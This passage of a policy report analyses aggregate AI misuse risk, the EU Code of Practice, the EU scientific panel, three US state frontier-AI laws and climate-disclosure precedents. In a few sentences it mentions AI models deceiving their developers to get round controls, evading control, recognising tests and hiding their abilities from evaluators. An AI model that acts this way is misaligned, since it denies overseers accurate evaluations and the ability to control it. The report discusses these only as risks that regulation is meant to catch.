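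Both conclusions are consistent with the companies' decision to add safeguards. A rough estimate is enough for a company to decide whether a particular precaution is worth taking. The panels are trying to establish the size of the risk to the world, so they need all five factors and the figures for every company.

### Five companies with the same limit

Suppose five companies each accept a 0.5 percent chance per year that someone uses their model to cause a disaster. If the chances are independent, the probability of a year without a disaster is 0.995 to the power of 5, or about 97.5 percent, so the total risk is about 2.5 percent a year. Over ten years, the probability of no disaster is 0.995 to the power of 50, or about 78 percent, which leaves about a 22 percent chance of at least one even if every company stays within its own limit.

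| Assumption | At least one disaster in a year | At least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One company at 0.5 percent | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Five companies, independent | 2.5% | 22% |
| Five companies that always fail together | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Five companies, independent, but the true risk at each is 1 percent | 4.9% | 39% |

The chances are unlikely to be fully independent. If one trick defeats every company's safeguards, for example, they will tend to fail together. In the extreme case in the third row, disasters happen at all five companies or at none, so the chance of at least one is no higher than for a single company. The average number of disasters is the same as before, but they happen five at a time, and a health service that could contain one outbreak might not cope with five.

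If all five estimates are correct, the total can't exceed 2.5 percent a year, however the risks are related. A greater worry is that the estimates are all too low. Companies draw on the same few uplift studies, so a study that understates the danger could mislead all of them. In the last row of the table, each company's true risk is twice its estimate, and the chance of a disaster over ten years rises from 22 to 39 percent.

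Attackers can also move between companies. Suppose five companies each have safeguards that stop 90 percent of the people who try to misuse their models. If the safeguards fail independently, someone who tries all five has a 41 percent chance of getting through at least once. Each company would correctly report a failure rate of 10 percent, and the companies that blocked this person would not know if the person had succeeded elsewhere.

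Ziosi and colleagues warned that comparing each new model only with a rival's latest can also hide the total increase in risk. If each of ten successive releases made an attacker 10 percent more likely to succeed than the one before, the last would make success 2.6 times as likely as it was before the first. A small trial of each release could miss the 10 percent increase every time.

However careful a company is, it cannot calculate the industry's total risk from its own safety framework. The calculation would require the other companies' estimates and knowledge of how far their users and weaknesses overlap. Someone would also have to divide the acceptable risk among the companies, and no company can impose a limit on its rivals. If society would tolerate 0.5 percent a year from the whole industry, each of five companies could contribute only about 0.1 percent, and all of them would have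 to reduce their share when a sixth entered the market.

### Shared risk models and a neutral incident centre

The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, published in September 2026, considers who could do this work. Participants agreed that several groups should build separate risk models, with different assumptions, instead of a single official one. If the models give similar answers, decision-makers can be more confident in the result. If they differ, the groups can look for the assumption that causes the difference.

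Models can also be useful to people who disagree about the size of the risk. Two groups using the formula above might differ a hundredfold over how many people would attempt an attack, but they would still agree that halving the rate of safeguard failure halves the risk that AI adds. That may be enough for a company choosing between two safeguards, but a regulator setting a limit for the whole industry would have to settle the disagreement about numbers.

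Models built by different groups are not necessarily independent. If every group takes its uplift figure from the Active Site trial, their agreement adds little evidence. Climate scientists have a similar problem when their models share errors. Some groups also use AI models in place of scarce human experts to estimate probabilities. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the technology being assessed is used in its own assessment.

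A central body would compare the models and report on them to decision-makers, much as the IPCC does for climate research. The workshop participants liked this idea but warned that such a body might understate the risk. They said the IPCC's need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred cautious estimates, and that its reports had tended to understate the pace of climate change. The workshop was small and did not test this view, and the Safety Report and the UN Panel are less exposed to such pressure because governments do not approve their wording.

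A search for agreement can hide danger even without political pressure. If five groups model the yearly chance of a disaster and get 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 5 percent, all five could sign a statement that the risk is at least 0.1 percent. The middle estimate is 0.5 percent, but the average is nearly 1.4 percent because one group's estimate is much higher. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention should know about that group and its reasons, even if the other four think it is wrong. A body that compares risk models should therefore publish the whole range.

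The participants also wanted an organisation, independent of government and industry, through which companies could share information about incidents. They pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because airlines hesitated to report problems directly to their regulator. For biological misuse, such an organisation could combine cases like Anthropic's five with those from other companies. Its staff might notice that several developers had blocked the same person, or that the same trick was working against all of them. This would improve the estimates of N and f.

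Companies may still withhold information for fear of leaks and lawsuits. Jackson and colleagues suggest telling the public the general finding and giving the specifics only to trusted technical bodies. They also suggest legal protection for companies that disclose a danger in good faith before they have fixed it. That protection would have to cover only the act of reporting. If it also covered the harm itself, a careless company could escape responsibility by reporting promptly.

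The groups could also use the centre's reports to decide when to update their risk models. Most participants thought that new evidence, such as a much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack, should trigger an update, and that a fixed schedule was not enough. Randomised trials could then check parts of each risk model. The Active Site trial shows how this might work. Forecasters had expected 27 percent of the AI group to finish, but only 5 percent did, so anyone who had used that forecast in a risk model would have known to revise it.

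Even a well-tested set of models would cover only the kinds of attack someone thought to include. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current estimates are best read as lower bounds on the risk. A regulator therefore can't rely on these estimates to show that the industry's total risk is below a limit.

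## Laws that connect company duties to outside science

The incident centre that Jackson and colleagues describe would work only if companies chose to report to it. Legislators can require companies to report incidents and to take account of outside scientists' findings. The European Union and three American states now have rules that require some of both, and six companies have made related promises to the White House. These arrangements differ in whether a company must use outside science when it assesses its models, and whether its own information reaches scientists or the public.

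### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which roughly means that a highly capable model could do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The company must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

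The Act leaves most of the detail to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The Code's chapter on safety and security duties concerns only a small number of companies, according to the European Commission. Signing is voluntary. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, though adherence is not conclusive proof.

Scientific ideas reached the Code partly through the people who wrote it. Bengio chaired one of the three working groups behind the chapter, and Marta Ziosi, lead author of *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, was vice-chair of another. The glossary uses "risk modelling" instead of the ambiguous term "threat modelling", which Ziosi and colleagues later discussed.

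Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. They must also look for other risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. A common list is useful because the companies' own lists differ.

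For each risk, signatories must gather "model-independent information", or evidence not tied to a particular model. The Code suggests literature reviews, expert interviews, forecasts and records of past incidents, and signatories must use what they learn when designing their tests. A company assessing biological misuse should therefore come across the Active Site trial with novices and reconsider how much it can learn from a written test.

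This is the clearest duty to use outside science among the rules discussed here, but it is loose. The company decides how widely to search, and the Code does not specifically require it to explain why it set a relevant study aside. Each signatory also chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk and justifies them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The signatory must include a safety margin, but the Code does not specify its size.

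The duty to share information with the AI Office is much stricter. Signatories must normally submit a report by the time a model goes on sale, justifying the release and describing the conditions that would invalidate the justification. The report includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. These samples might let officials tell whether a model failed because it lacked an ability or because it refused the task. Only national security law can justify redactions.

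However, the Code requires the report only for models that reach the market. If a company shelves a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, it can keep the test results private.

The AI Office is also in a better position than any company to estimate the industry's total risk, since it receives reports from every signatory. But the Code allows companies to express a risk as a number or as a word such as "moderate", and ratings given in words can't be added up.

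Companies have to report serious incidents within a set time of learning that their model was involved: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Signatories also have to include in their reports any related patterns they have noticed, such as data on near misses.

Scientists outside the AI Office get much less information. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. Independent evaluators may be a better source. Before a release, a signatory must have qualified outsiders test the model, unless the model is similar to or safer than one it has already assessed, or an early search has found nobody suitable. A signatory that finds nobody must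 allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

After the release, the company usually has to give some evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and except in unusual cases it cannot delay their findings by more than 30 business days. The Safety Report could cite those findings, but its writers have no right to see the confidential reports.

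### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Act also gives scientists an official way to raise an alarm. Article 68 creates a scientific panel to advise the AI Office and national authorities. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reports in *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) that the Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026. Members serve renewable two-year terms. They must be independent of AI providers and publish declarations of interests, as critics have asked of the UN Panel.

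Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the test for systemic risk. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model and request changes. *Recital 163*, part of the Act's explanatory text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes alerts as a way to trigger follow-ups such as investigations.

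Suppose a university team publishes a way around a new model's biological safeguards, and the company announces that it has fixed the problem. The panel may not be able to check the fix from published research alone. If a third of its 60 members (20) agree, the panel can ask the Commission to request the company's records, although the AI Office may refuse. If the records suggest that the fix does not work, the panel can issue an alert by simple majority, or 31 votes if everyone takes part.

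The Commission does not have to act on an alert. But an alert goes to one institution with the power to investigate, while findings in the Safety Report are addressed to governments in general. The panel can send an alert without proof of harm if it has "reason to suspect" a risk.

Panel members must keep company data confidential, so they can't pass it to the UN Panel or the Safety Report's writers. They may be able to publish a general conclusion, since their panel normally makes its opinions and recommendations public.

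The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began in August 2026. Four months later, no qualified alert or fine under them seems to have become public. This is weak evidence either way, because the panel was only two months old when the powers began and the AI Office can settle problems with companies privately. Companies also have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

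### Three American states

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York completed its RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws share a core template. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it.

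The frameworks deal with "catastrophic risk", which *California SB 53* (2025; text from AGORA, an online collection of AI legislation) defines by the harm from a single incident. The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. It must also involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evades control. A thousand separate frauds costing $2 million each would not qualify, although they would cause $2 billion of damage in total. The law does not list manipulation, one of the four risks the EU names.

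The definition does improve on some companies' way of measuring uplift. It excludes information people can already find in similar form, but only if they can find it outside general-purpose AI models. A developer therefore can't discount a dangerous answer because a rival's chatbot already gives it. Ziosi and colleagues warned about this kind of comparison.

The laws require little use of outside science. A framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", and how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards. A company that described a modest approach and followed it might well comply.

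The penalties may discourage companies from making specific commitments. California can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks its own framework, and New York can seek up to $3 million for repeat violations. A company that promises a particular test before every release can be penalized for skipping it, so cautious lawyers have a reason to prefer vague wording that the company can't violate, such as "may consider" testing. Stelling and colleagues found that many frameworks were already vague.

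California uses scientific literature to review which companies the law covers. From 2027, its Department of Technology must assess recent evidence every year and recommend whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". This could help if developers keep finding ways to improve models without using more computing power in training. But the department can only advise the legislature.

New York can adapt some of its requirements without a new law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write rules, including extra reporting requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that the department has led on cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade, so it has experience supervising a technical subject.

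California gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls this difference a marked departure from California's law. Illinois also allows 72 hours. In all three states, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

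The definition of an incident matters more than the deadlines. In most cases, an incident must involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, with no injuries and less than $1 billion of damage, would count only if the model had also deceived its developer to get round its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The EU Code, by contrast, covers serious cyberattacks whether or not anyone is hurt.

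When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It can redact trade secrets and security details but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. It confidentially sends state officials its incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from using models internally.

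Scientists will learn about incidents mainly from yearly state reports that combine the cases and leave out names. California's begin in 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. If five developers report four incidents in total, officials may have to remove so much detail to hide the companies' identities that researchers can't tell what went wrong.

### Audits and the White House accord

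California and New York both dropped plans for compulsory audits. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits starting in 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* analysis explained that the delay would give a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. New York's final law omits an audit requirement that appeared in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

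Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois became the first state to require independent audits. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later in the version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days.

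The audit covers the company's compliance with the law, including with its own framework. If a company promised two weeks of testing before each release, the auditor can confirm that it tested for two weeks but does not have to judge whether that was long enough. Independent scientists would still have to judge that, and the published audit would at least give them a reliable record of what the company did.

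Some companies may have auditors sooner because of a voluntary promise to the federal government. On 29 September 2026, they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI.

On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. Until then, an auditor can record what a company does but has no agreed minimum to measure it against. Neither deadline requires a company to use outside research or publish its auditor's findings.

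The accord could become more important if the state laws fail. A federal executive order directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the New York and California laws could conflict with it.

### Who decides what best practice is

The Code's glossary defines "best practice" as the methods "accepted amongst providers" as the best for assessing and reducing systemic risk. Providers are the companies that have to comply. California's and New York's laws refer to "industry-consensus" best practices, but neither defines the term.

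If none of the five leading developers runs a three-month test for a particular danger, the test is not accepted practice, so a company can skip it and still meet the standard. If one developer starts using the test, the other four can argue that there is no consensus. Industry practice is also an undemanding standard in some areas, as Stelling and colleagues' scores for internal audit suggest.

The Code reduces this problem because many of its duties require the "state of the art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. A university team that finds a better way to detect when a model is hiding its abilities could therefore raise the standard signatories must meet. But someone must establish that the new method is better, and the company that would have to pay for it judges first.

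The usual alternative is a standards body such as ISO, where committees of experts negotiate detailed requirements that laws can then refer to. All three state laws mention national and international standards, and under the Code, signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same matters. A good standard could specify how many attempts a tester should make to break a model's safeguards, which would make two companies' results comparable.

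ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, contains nothing so specific. Standards committees often take years to agree, and companies supply many of the experts because they can afford to. A standard may therefore reflect little more than industry consensus unless governments pay for independent scientists to take part.

Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute can work faster because their staff could recommend a test without waiting for companies to agree on it. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that federal agencies should be able to start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the result. This would give the decision to people who answer to the public, although a government that wanted its own companies to win an AI race could set the standard low.

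The Safety Report and the UN Panel avoid prescribing what companies should do, but a law could still require each company to explain how it had responded to their findings. Under such a law, after the Safety Report warned that models can recognise tests, a company would have had to show how it dealt with this or why its model was unaffected. The scientists would not need to recommend anything, and the company could choose its own method.

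The Code already contains most of what is needed to connect company duties to the two international assessments. When signatories look for risks beyond the four it names, they must consider relevant information from the AI Office, the EU's scientific panel and other initiatives that the AI Office endorses for this purpose. The AI Office could endorse the two assessments. It would still need to ask companies for a written response, because a duty to consider a finding is easy to meet and hard to check.

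So far, the Safety Report has had little direct legal effect. The Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not mention it, and no court is known to have relied on it. California's legislature cited a different expert assessment, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Governor Gavin Newsom had convened the working group behind it after he vetoed an earlier AI bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysis. The group was advising one government on an upcoming decision, and it recommended policy principles, which the Safety Report does not do.

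There are good reasons to keep companies' duties flexible. A law requiring written biology tests in 2023, for example, would have forced companies to keep running them after the tests stopped offering much reassurance. Samwald and colleagues describe the search for effective methods as "an evolving challenge" and want the Code to recognise alternatives that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. Detailed rules can also favour large companies, which can afford more lawyers.

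But flexible duties need a well-informed regulator. The AI Office receives a company's full reasoning and test results, so its staff have a chance of telling a better method from one that is merely cheaper. US state officials will mostly see summaries, so they need outside standards more.

### How the rules compare

| Rules | Must companies use outside science? | Where does company information go? | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside testing or audit |
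|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, but they choose how widely to search | Full reports to the AI Office; summaries and some evaluators' findings to the public | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Independent testing before release, with exceptions |
| EU scientific panel | Signatories of the Code must consider relevant information from it | The panel can seek company data through the Commission but must keep it confidential | None of its own | Its experts may take part in the Commission's evaluations |
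| California SB 53 | Only by describing their approach to standards and best practice | Public summaries; confidential reports to the state; yearly anonymised reports from 2027 | 15 days | No audit required |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, with yearly reports from 2028 | 72 hours | No audit required |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California, with yearly reports from 2029, plus a redacted audit report | 72 hours | Yearly audit from 2028 |
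| White House accord | Not part of the announced deadlines | Not part of the announced deadlines | None announced | Companies to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 |

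## Climate: from IPCC reports to company disclosures

Climate policy has connected scientific assessment to company reporting for longer than AI policy has. But the IPCC writes for governments, and its findings pass through several other institutions before they affect a company's annual report.

In 2017 the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), a group drawn from financial firms and other companies, recommended what companies should tell investors about climate risk. In 2023 the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), a private body that writes reporting standards, turned the recommendations into a standard, IFRS S2, which governments can make compulsory.

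| Step | Who decides | What they hand on |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC assessment | Scientists write the reports, and governments approve the summary | Findings on warming, its effects and ways to limit it |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Governments | A temperature goal |
| Scenarios | Modelling groups | Possible paths for emissions, energy use and prices |
| TCFD recommendations (2017) | A task force that financial regulators set up | A request that companies test their strategies against scenarios |
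| IFRS S2 (2023) and national laws | The ISSB, then governments | Reporting rules |
| Company report | The company's managers and board | The company's account of its own risks |

### How governments approve the IPCC's findings

The IPCC's 195 member governments decide whether to produce a report, elect the scientists who lead it and approve its outline (Hughes, *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*). Unpaid authors then review the research and write the chapters, and governments comment on a later draft.

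Governments endorse the finished text in three ways, according to the IPCC (2024). They "accept" a full report without debating its wording. They "adopt" the synthesis report, which combines the main reports of a cycle, section by section. They "approve" each Summary for Policymakers, the short version for ministers and officials, line by line.

An IPCC approval session usually lasts a week. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* draws partly on observations of IPCC meetings between 2014 and 2022. The report's authors sit on a podium and respond to delegates' requests for changes. If a few countries object to a sentence, the chair may send their delegates to the back of the room to settle it with the authors. A wider dispute goes to a separate group with two chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. A sentence passes when nobody else asks to speak. If the delegates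 can't agree, they can record the disagreement or delete the sentence.

Delegates can't easily change a statement without the authors' consent, because doing so would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. They can therefore remove or blur a finding more easily than insert a false one. In 2014, delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from a synthesis report. The authors threatened to resign, and the two sides agreed on a text the next day.

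Other disputes went less well for the authors. Several governments did not want a 2014 summary to include a graph of emissions by countries' income level or a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, had worked. Both touched on the negotiations for the Paris Agreement. Some authors complained afterwards that governments had written a summary by policymakers instead of one for them. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that major emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened the message of another summary in 2023. It relied on the only media outlet allowed to observe the talks.

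De Pryck thinks most government comments make the text clearer and some give overly theoretical statements a useful "reality check". But the book chapter *Politics of approval* notes that delegates often receive the final draft only a day or even an hour before the session opens. One or two officials from a poor country can't divide up such a document overnight the way a large delegation can.

Until 1995, companies could influence the wording more directly, because business and environmental groups were allowed to speak during line-by-line approval. That year, observers saw the Global Climate Coalition, a US industry group, interacting with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations in ways that seemed to delay the meeting. Hughes reports that the IPCC then curtailed this kind of participation. A company can still lobby its own government, which takes part in the approval.

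Approval makes it harder for a government to disown the findings, but does not commit it to accept or act on them. After approving a 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States formally stated that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At a climate summit later that year, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the report.

### What the IPCC can miss

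Governments can weaken the summary more easily than the chapters, but few company staff will read all the chapters. In the sixth assessment cycle, which ended in 2023, two of the main reports exceeded 2,000 pages and the third exceeded 3,000 (Al Khourdajie, 2025, *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*).

Despite their length, IPCC reports cover a shrinking share of climate research. The number of studies cited equaled about 60 percent of the climate literature in the first assessment, in 1990, and about 15 percent in the sixth. Most of this decline probably reflects the growth of the literature, which can lower the share even when the IPCC cites more studies than before.

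A low share does not prove that the IPCC missed anything important, since many papers repeat earlier results and its authors may have become more selective. Al Khourdajie is concerned that the authors could overlook a critical finding or give it too little weight. Software can help find and sort papers, but he argues that current tools can't judge how good a study is or weigh conflicting results.

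Hughes points out that researchers lack data on some of the regions most vulnerable to climate change, and that international journals pay less attention to developing countries' concerns. A company with a factory in one of these regions may therefore find little in an IPCC report about the floods or heat it should expect there.

### The dispute over the next reports

The IPCC has started its seventh assessment without an agreed timetable. At a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, governments failed for the sixth time to agree when to publish the three main reports, which cover climate science, the impacts of warming and ways to limit it. They also failed to agree on a budget, according to a *Q&A* (2026) by Carbon Brief, a specialist climate news site.

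Some governments want all three reports to be ready for the second "global stocktake", a review of countries' collective progress under the Paris Agreement that ends at a summit in late 2028. Others want the second and third reports published afterwards, with India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal. The meeting narrowed the choice to four options, according to *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), an article for the campaign group Third World Network.

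| Option | Climate science | Impacts | Limiting warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Under every option, only the report on climate science would be ready before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. So governments are arguing about whether the other two reports will be ready for the political decisions at the summit.

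Both sides have a reasonable case. Governments will use the stocktake to guide decisions on emissions targets and finance, so they need recent evidence on what works and what it costs. But the IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, and Bomzan describes the faster schedule as unprecedented. A rushed assessment might leave out more research, especially from scientists with little institutional support. Some governments may also prefer a report on cutting emissions to come out when it can't affect the negotiations.

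The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that the reports could be ready in time only if governments agreed a timetable by the end of 2026. On 4 December, governments agreed the 2027 budget but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The IPCC announced that its work could continue, but Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the working group on climate science, called the announcement "optimistic", even "misleading", because the work would continue under very difficult conditions.

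The United States has meanwhile withdrawn from the IPCC. In January 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to withdraw from a list of international organisations. For UN bodies, the order in the Federal Register (2026) defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding, as far as the law permits. A country can't formally resign from the IPCC, because any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take part, so a government leaves by staying away.

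The United States had already missed two IPCC sessions in 2025, its first absences since 1988, and had paid nothing that year. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the withdrawal, the country has given roughly $67 million, about 30 percent of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history. That averages less than $2 million a year, which other governments could easily replace.

The loss of political support may matter more. Fifty-five of the people writing the new reports work at American institutions, and universities and philanthropies are raising money for their travel. But if the US government stays away from the approval sessions, it will have no say in the wording and can more easily dismiss the results.

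These delays affect companies less than governments. The sixth assessment's report on climate science came out in August 2021, and the next one will come at least six and a half years later. A company can still use the older report because scientists' understanding of basic climate physics changes slowly, and modelling groups update their scenarios between reports. An assessment that old would be far less useful to companies testing AI models.

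### From a temperature goal to a scenario

In the Paris Agreement, governments agreed to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Scientists informed the negotiations, but governments made the political decision about how much warming to accept. When they adopted the agreement, they asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C, which came out three years later. No comparable agreement sets a limit on the risk from AI.

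A temperature projection is of little use to a company without estimates of how fast demand for its products might fall or how much it might have to pay for its emissions. Modelling groups at universities, research institutes and bodies such as the International Energy Agency supply these figures in scenarios, which are consistent sets of assumptions about how the economy, technology and policy could develop. The IPCC assesses many of these scenarios but doesn't do the modelling itself.

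Many scenarios meet the same temperature goal. Countries could quickly stop burning oil, or they could burn it for longer and later remove large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. Both might keep warming below 2°C, but an oil company would earn much more in the second scenario. A modeller who assumes that carbon removal will be cheap therefore makes oil companies look safer, even with the same climate science and temperature goal.

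### What the TCFD asked companies to report

The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) came from financial regulators, not the IPCC. The finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of major economies, worried that investors lacked the information to price climate risks and that asset values could fall suddenly. They asked the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, to examine the issue. The board set up the TCFD in December 2015, with members from banks, insurers, pension funds, large industrial companies, accounting firms and credit rating agencies.

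The task force recommended eleven disclosures under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. In the most demanding one, a company describes how well its strategy would hold up under different climate scenarios, including one with warming of 2°C or less.

Suppose an oil company plans a field that will cost $6 billion to develop and will produce 200 million barrels, each of which costs $30 to extract. If oil sells for $70, the company earns $40 a barrel, or $8 billion in total, and makes a profit of $2 billion after development costs. The planning team then chooses a 2°C scenario in which demand falls and oil sells for $50. In that scenario, the field earns only $4 billion and the company loses $2 billion after development costs, which an investor would want to know.

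But the company chooses the scenario. If it picks one with plenty of carbon removal, the price might fall only to $62, and the field would still make $400 million. The company could then truthfully report that its strategy is resilient in a 2°C world. To judge that statement, an investor would need to know the assumed price and the prices in other scenarios.

The test also covers only risk to the company. Burning 200 million barrels of oil releases roughly 86 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If each tonne does $100 of damage, the total harm is $8.6 billion, more than four times the profit the company originally expected. This harm enters the calculation only if someone makes the company pay for it or customers buy less oil because of it.

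Companies' answers can also contradict one another. Suppose five oil producers each sell 20 units a year, and all use a scenario in which total demand falls from 100 units to 70. Each reports that it would still sell 20 because its oil is cheaper than its rivals'. Their expected sales total 100 units, 30 more than the scenario's demand, so at least two of them must be wrong. An investor who reads only one report can't see this, and the TCFD did not ask anyone to check the total.

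### Financial and impact materiality

Companies don't report everything they know. They report what is "material", and reporting rules define that word in different ways.

The ISSB uses financial materiality, under which a company must report what could affect investors' decisions about it. Its climate standard, IFRS S2, covers everything the TCFD recommended and adds requirements such as industry-specific metrics and details of any carbon credits a company plans to use to meet its targets. Companies that apply IFRS S2 will largely meet the TCFD's recommendations, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Progress Report on Climate-Related Disclosures* (2023).

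IFRS S2 is less demanding about which scenarios companies use. It requires them to assess their resilience using scenarios and to disclose whether any of these matched the latest international climate agreement, but it does not require them to include one that does. A company that tests its strategy only against a much hotter world can therefore comply by disclosing that none of its scenarios matched the Paris goal.

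Under impact materiality, a company must report its significant effects on people, society and the environment, whether or not investors care about them. The company judges how serious each effect is, how widespread it is and how hard it would be to reverse. If an effect has not happened yet, the company also considers how likely it is.

The European Sustainability Reporting Standards use both tests, an approach known as double materiality. A company has to report a subject that passes either one. Suppose a factory uses so much water during droughts that a nearby village's wells run dry. If the villagers can't sue and the factory's own supply is secure, investors may have no reason to care. A company applying only the financial test could then leave the wells out of its report, but the European standards would require it to include them.

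The two tests often lead to the same disclosure for greenhouse gas emissions. IFRS S2 requires a company to disclose its own emissions and those of its suppliers and customers, because investors want to know what a future carbon tax might cost. The oil company would probably have to report the 86 million tonnes under both sets of rules. The European standards also require companies with a plan for cutting emissions to explain how it fits the 1.5°C goal.

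The boundary between the tests can also move, because an effect on others becomes a cost to the company if a government starts charging for emissions or a court awards damages to the village. Investors who expect this will want to know about the effect beforehand. Financial materiality therefore covers harm to the public when the law is likely to make companies pay for it, but leaves out much of the rest.

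Some regulators told the Financial Stability Board that the two meanings of "material" make reports harder to compare. A company that calls a risk "not material" in one country may have to describe it at length in another. The definitions of risk in ISO 31000 and in product safety differ in much the same way.

### How companies responded

The TCFD measured its progress by using AI software to check whether the reports of 1,365 public companies covered its eleven items. The TCFD (2023) found that 58 percent of the companies covered at least five items for the 2022 financial year, up from 18 percent two years earlier. Only 4 percent covered all eleven.

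Companies were least likely to report how their strategies would hold up under different scenarios. About 150 of the 1,365 companies (11 percent) did so, while 71 percent reported the measures they use to assess climate risks and 66 percent reported on emissions. In a larger group of about 3,100 companies, 10 percent of energy companies reported on the resilience of their strategies, compared with 2 percent of technology and media companies. The share reporting on it was 16 percent in Europe and 3 percent in North America.

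Part of the reason is that the analysis is hard. In a separate survey of more than 200 companies, nearly 90 percent rated this disclosure as somewhat or very difficult. But in an earlier survey (TCFD 2019), three in five of the companies that considered climate risk material and used scenarios to test their strategies did not disclose how resilient those strategies were. The task force thought this was because companies were still learning the method. A company that finds its strategy would fail also has an obvious reason not to publish the result.

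Companies were about four times more likely to put climate information in sustainability or annual reports than in financial filings. The TCFD had recommended financial filings, partly because companies check them more carefully. The asset managers and pension funds the TCFD surveyed said their biggest problem in reporting on climate was a lack of information from the companies they invested in.

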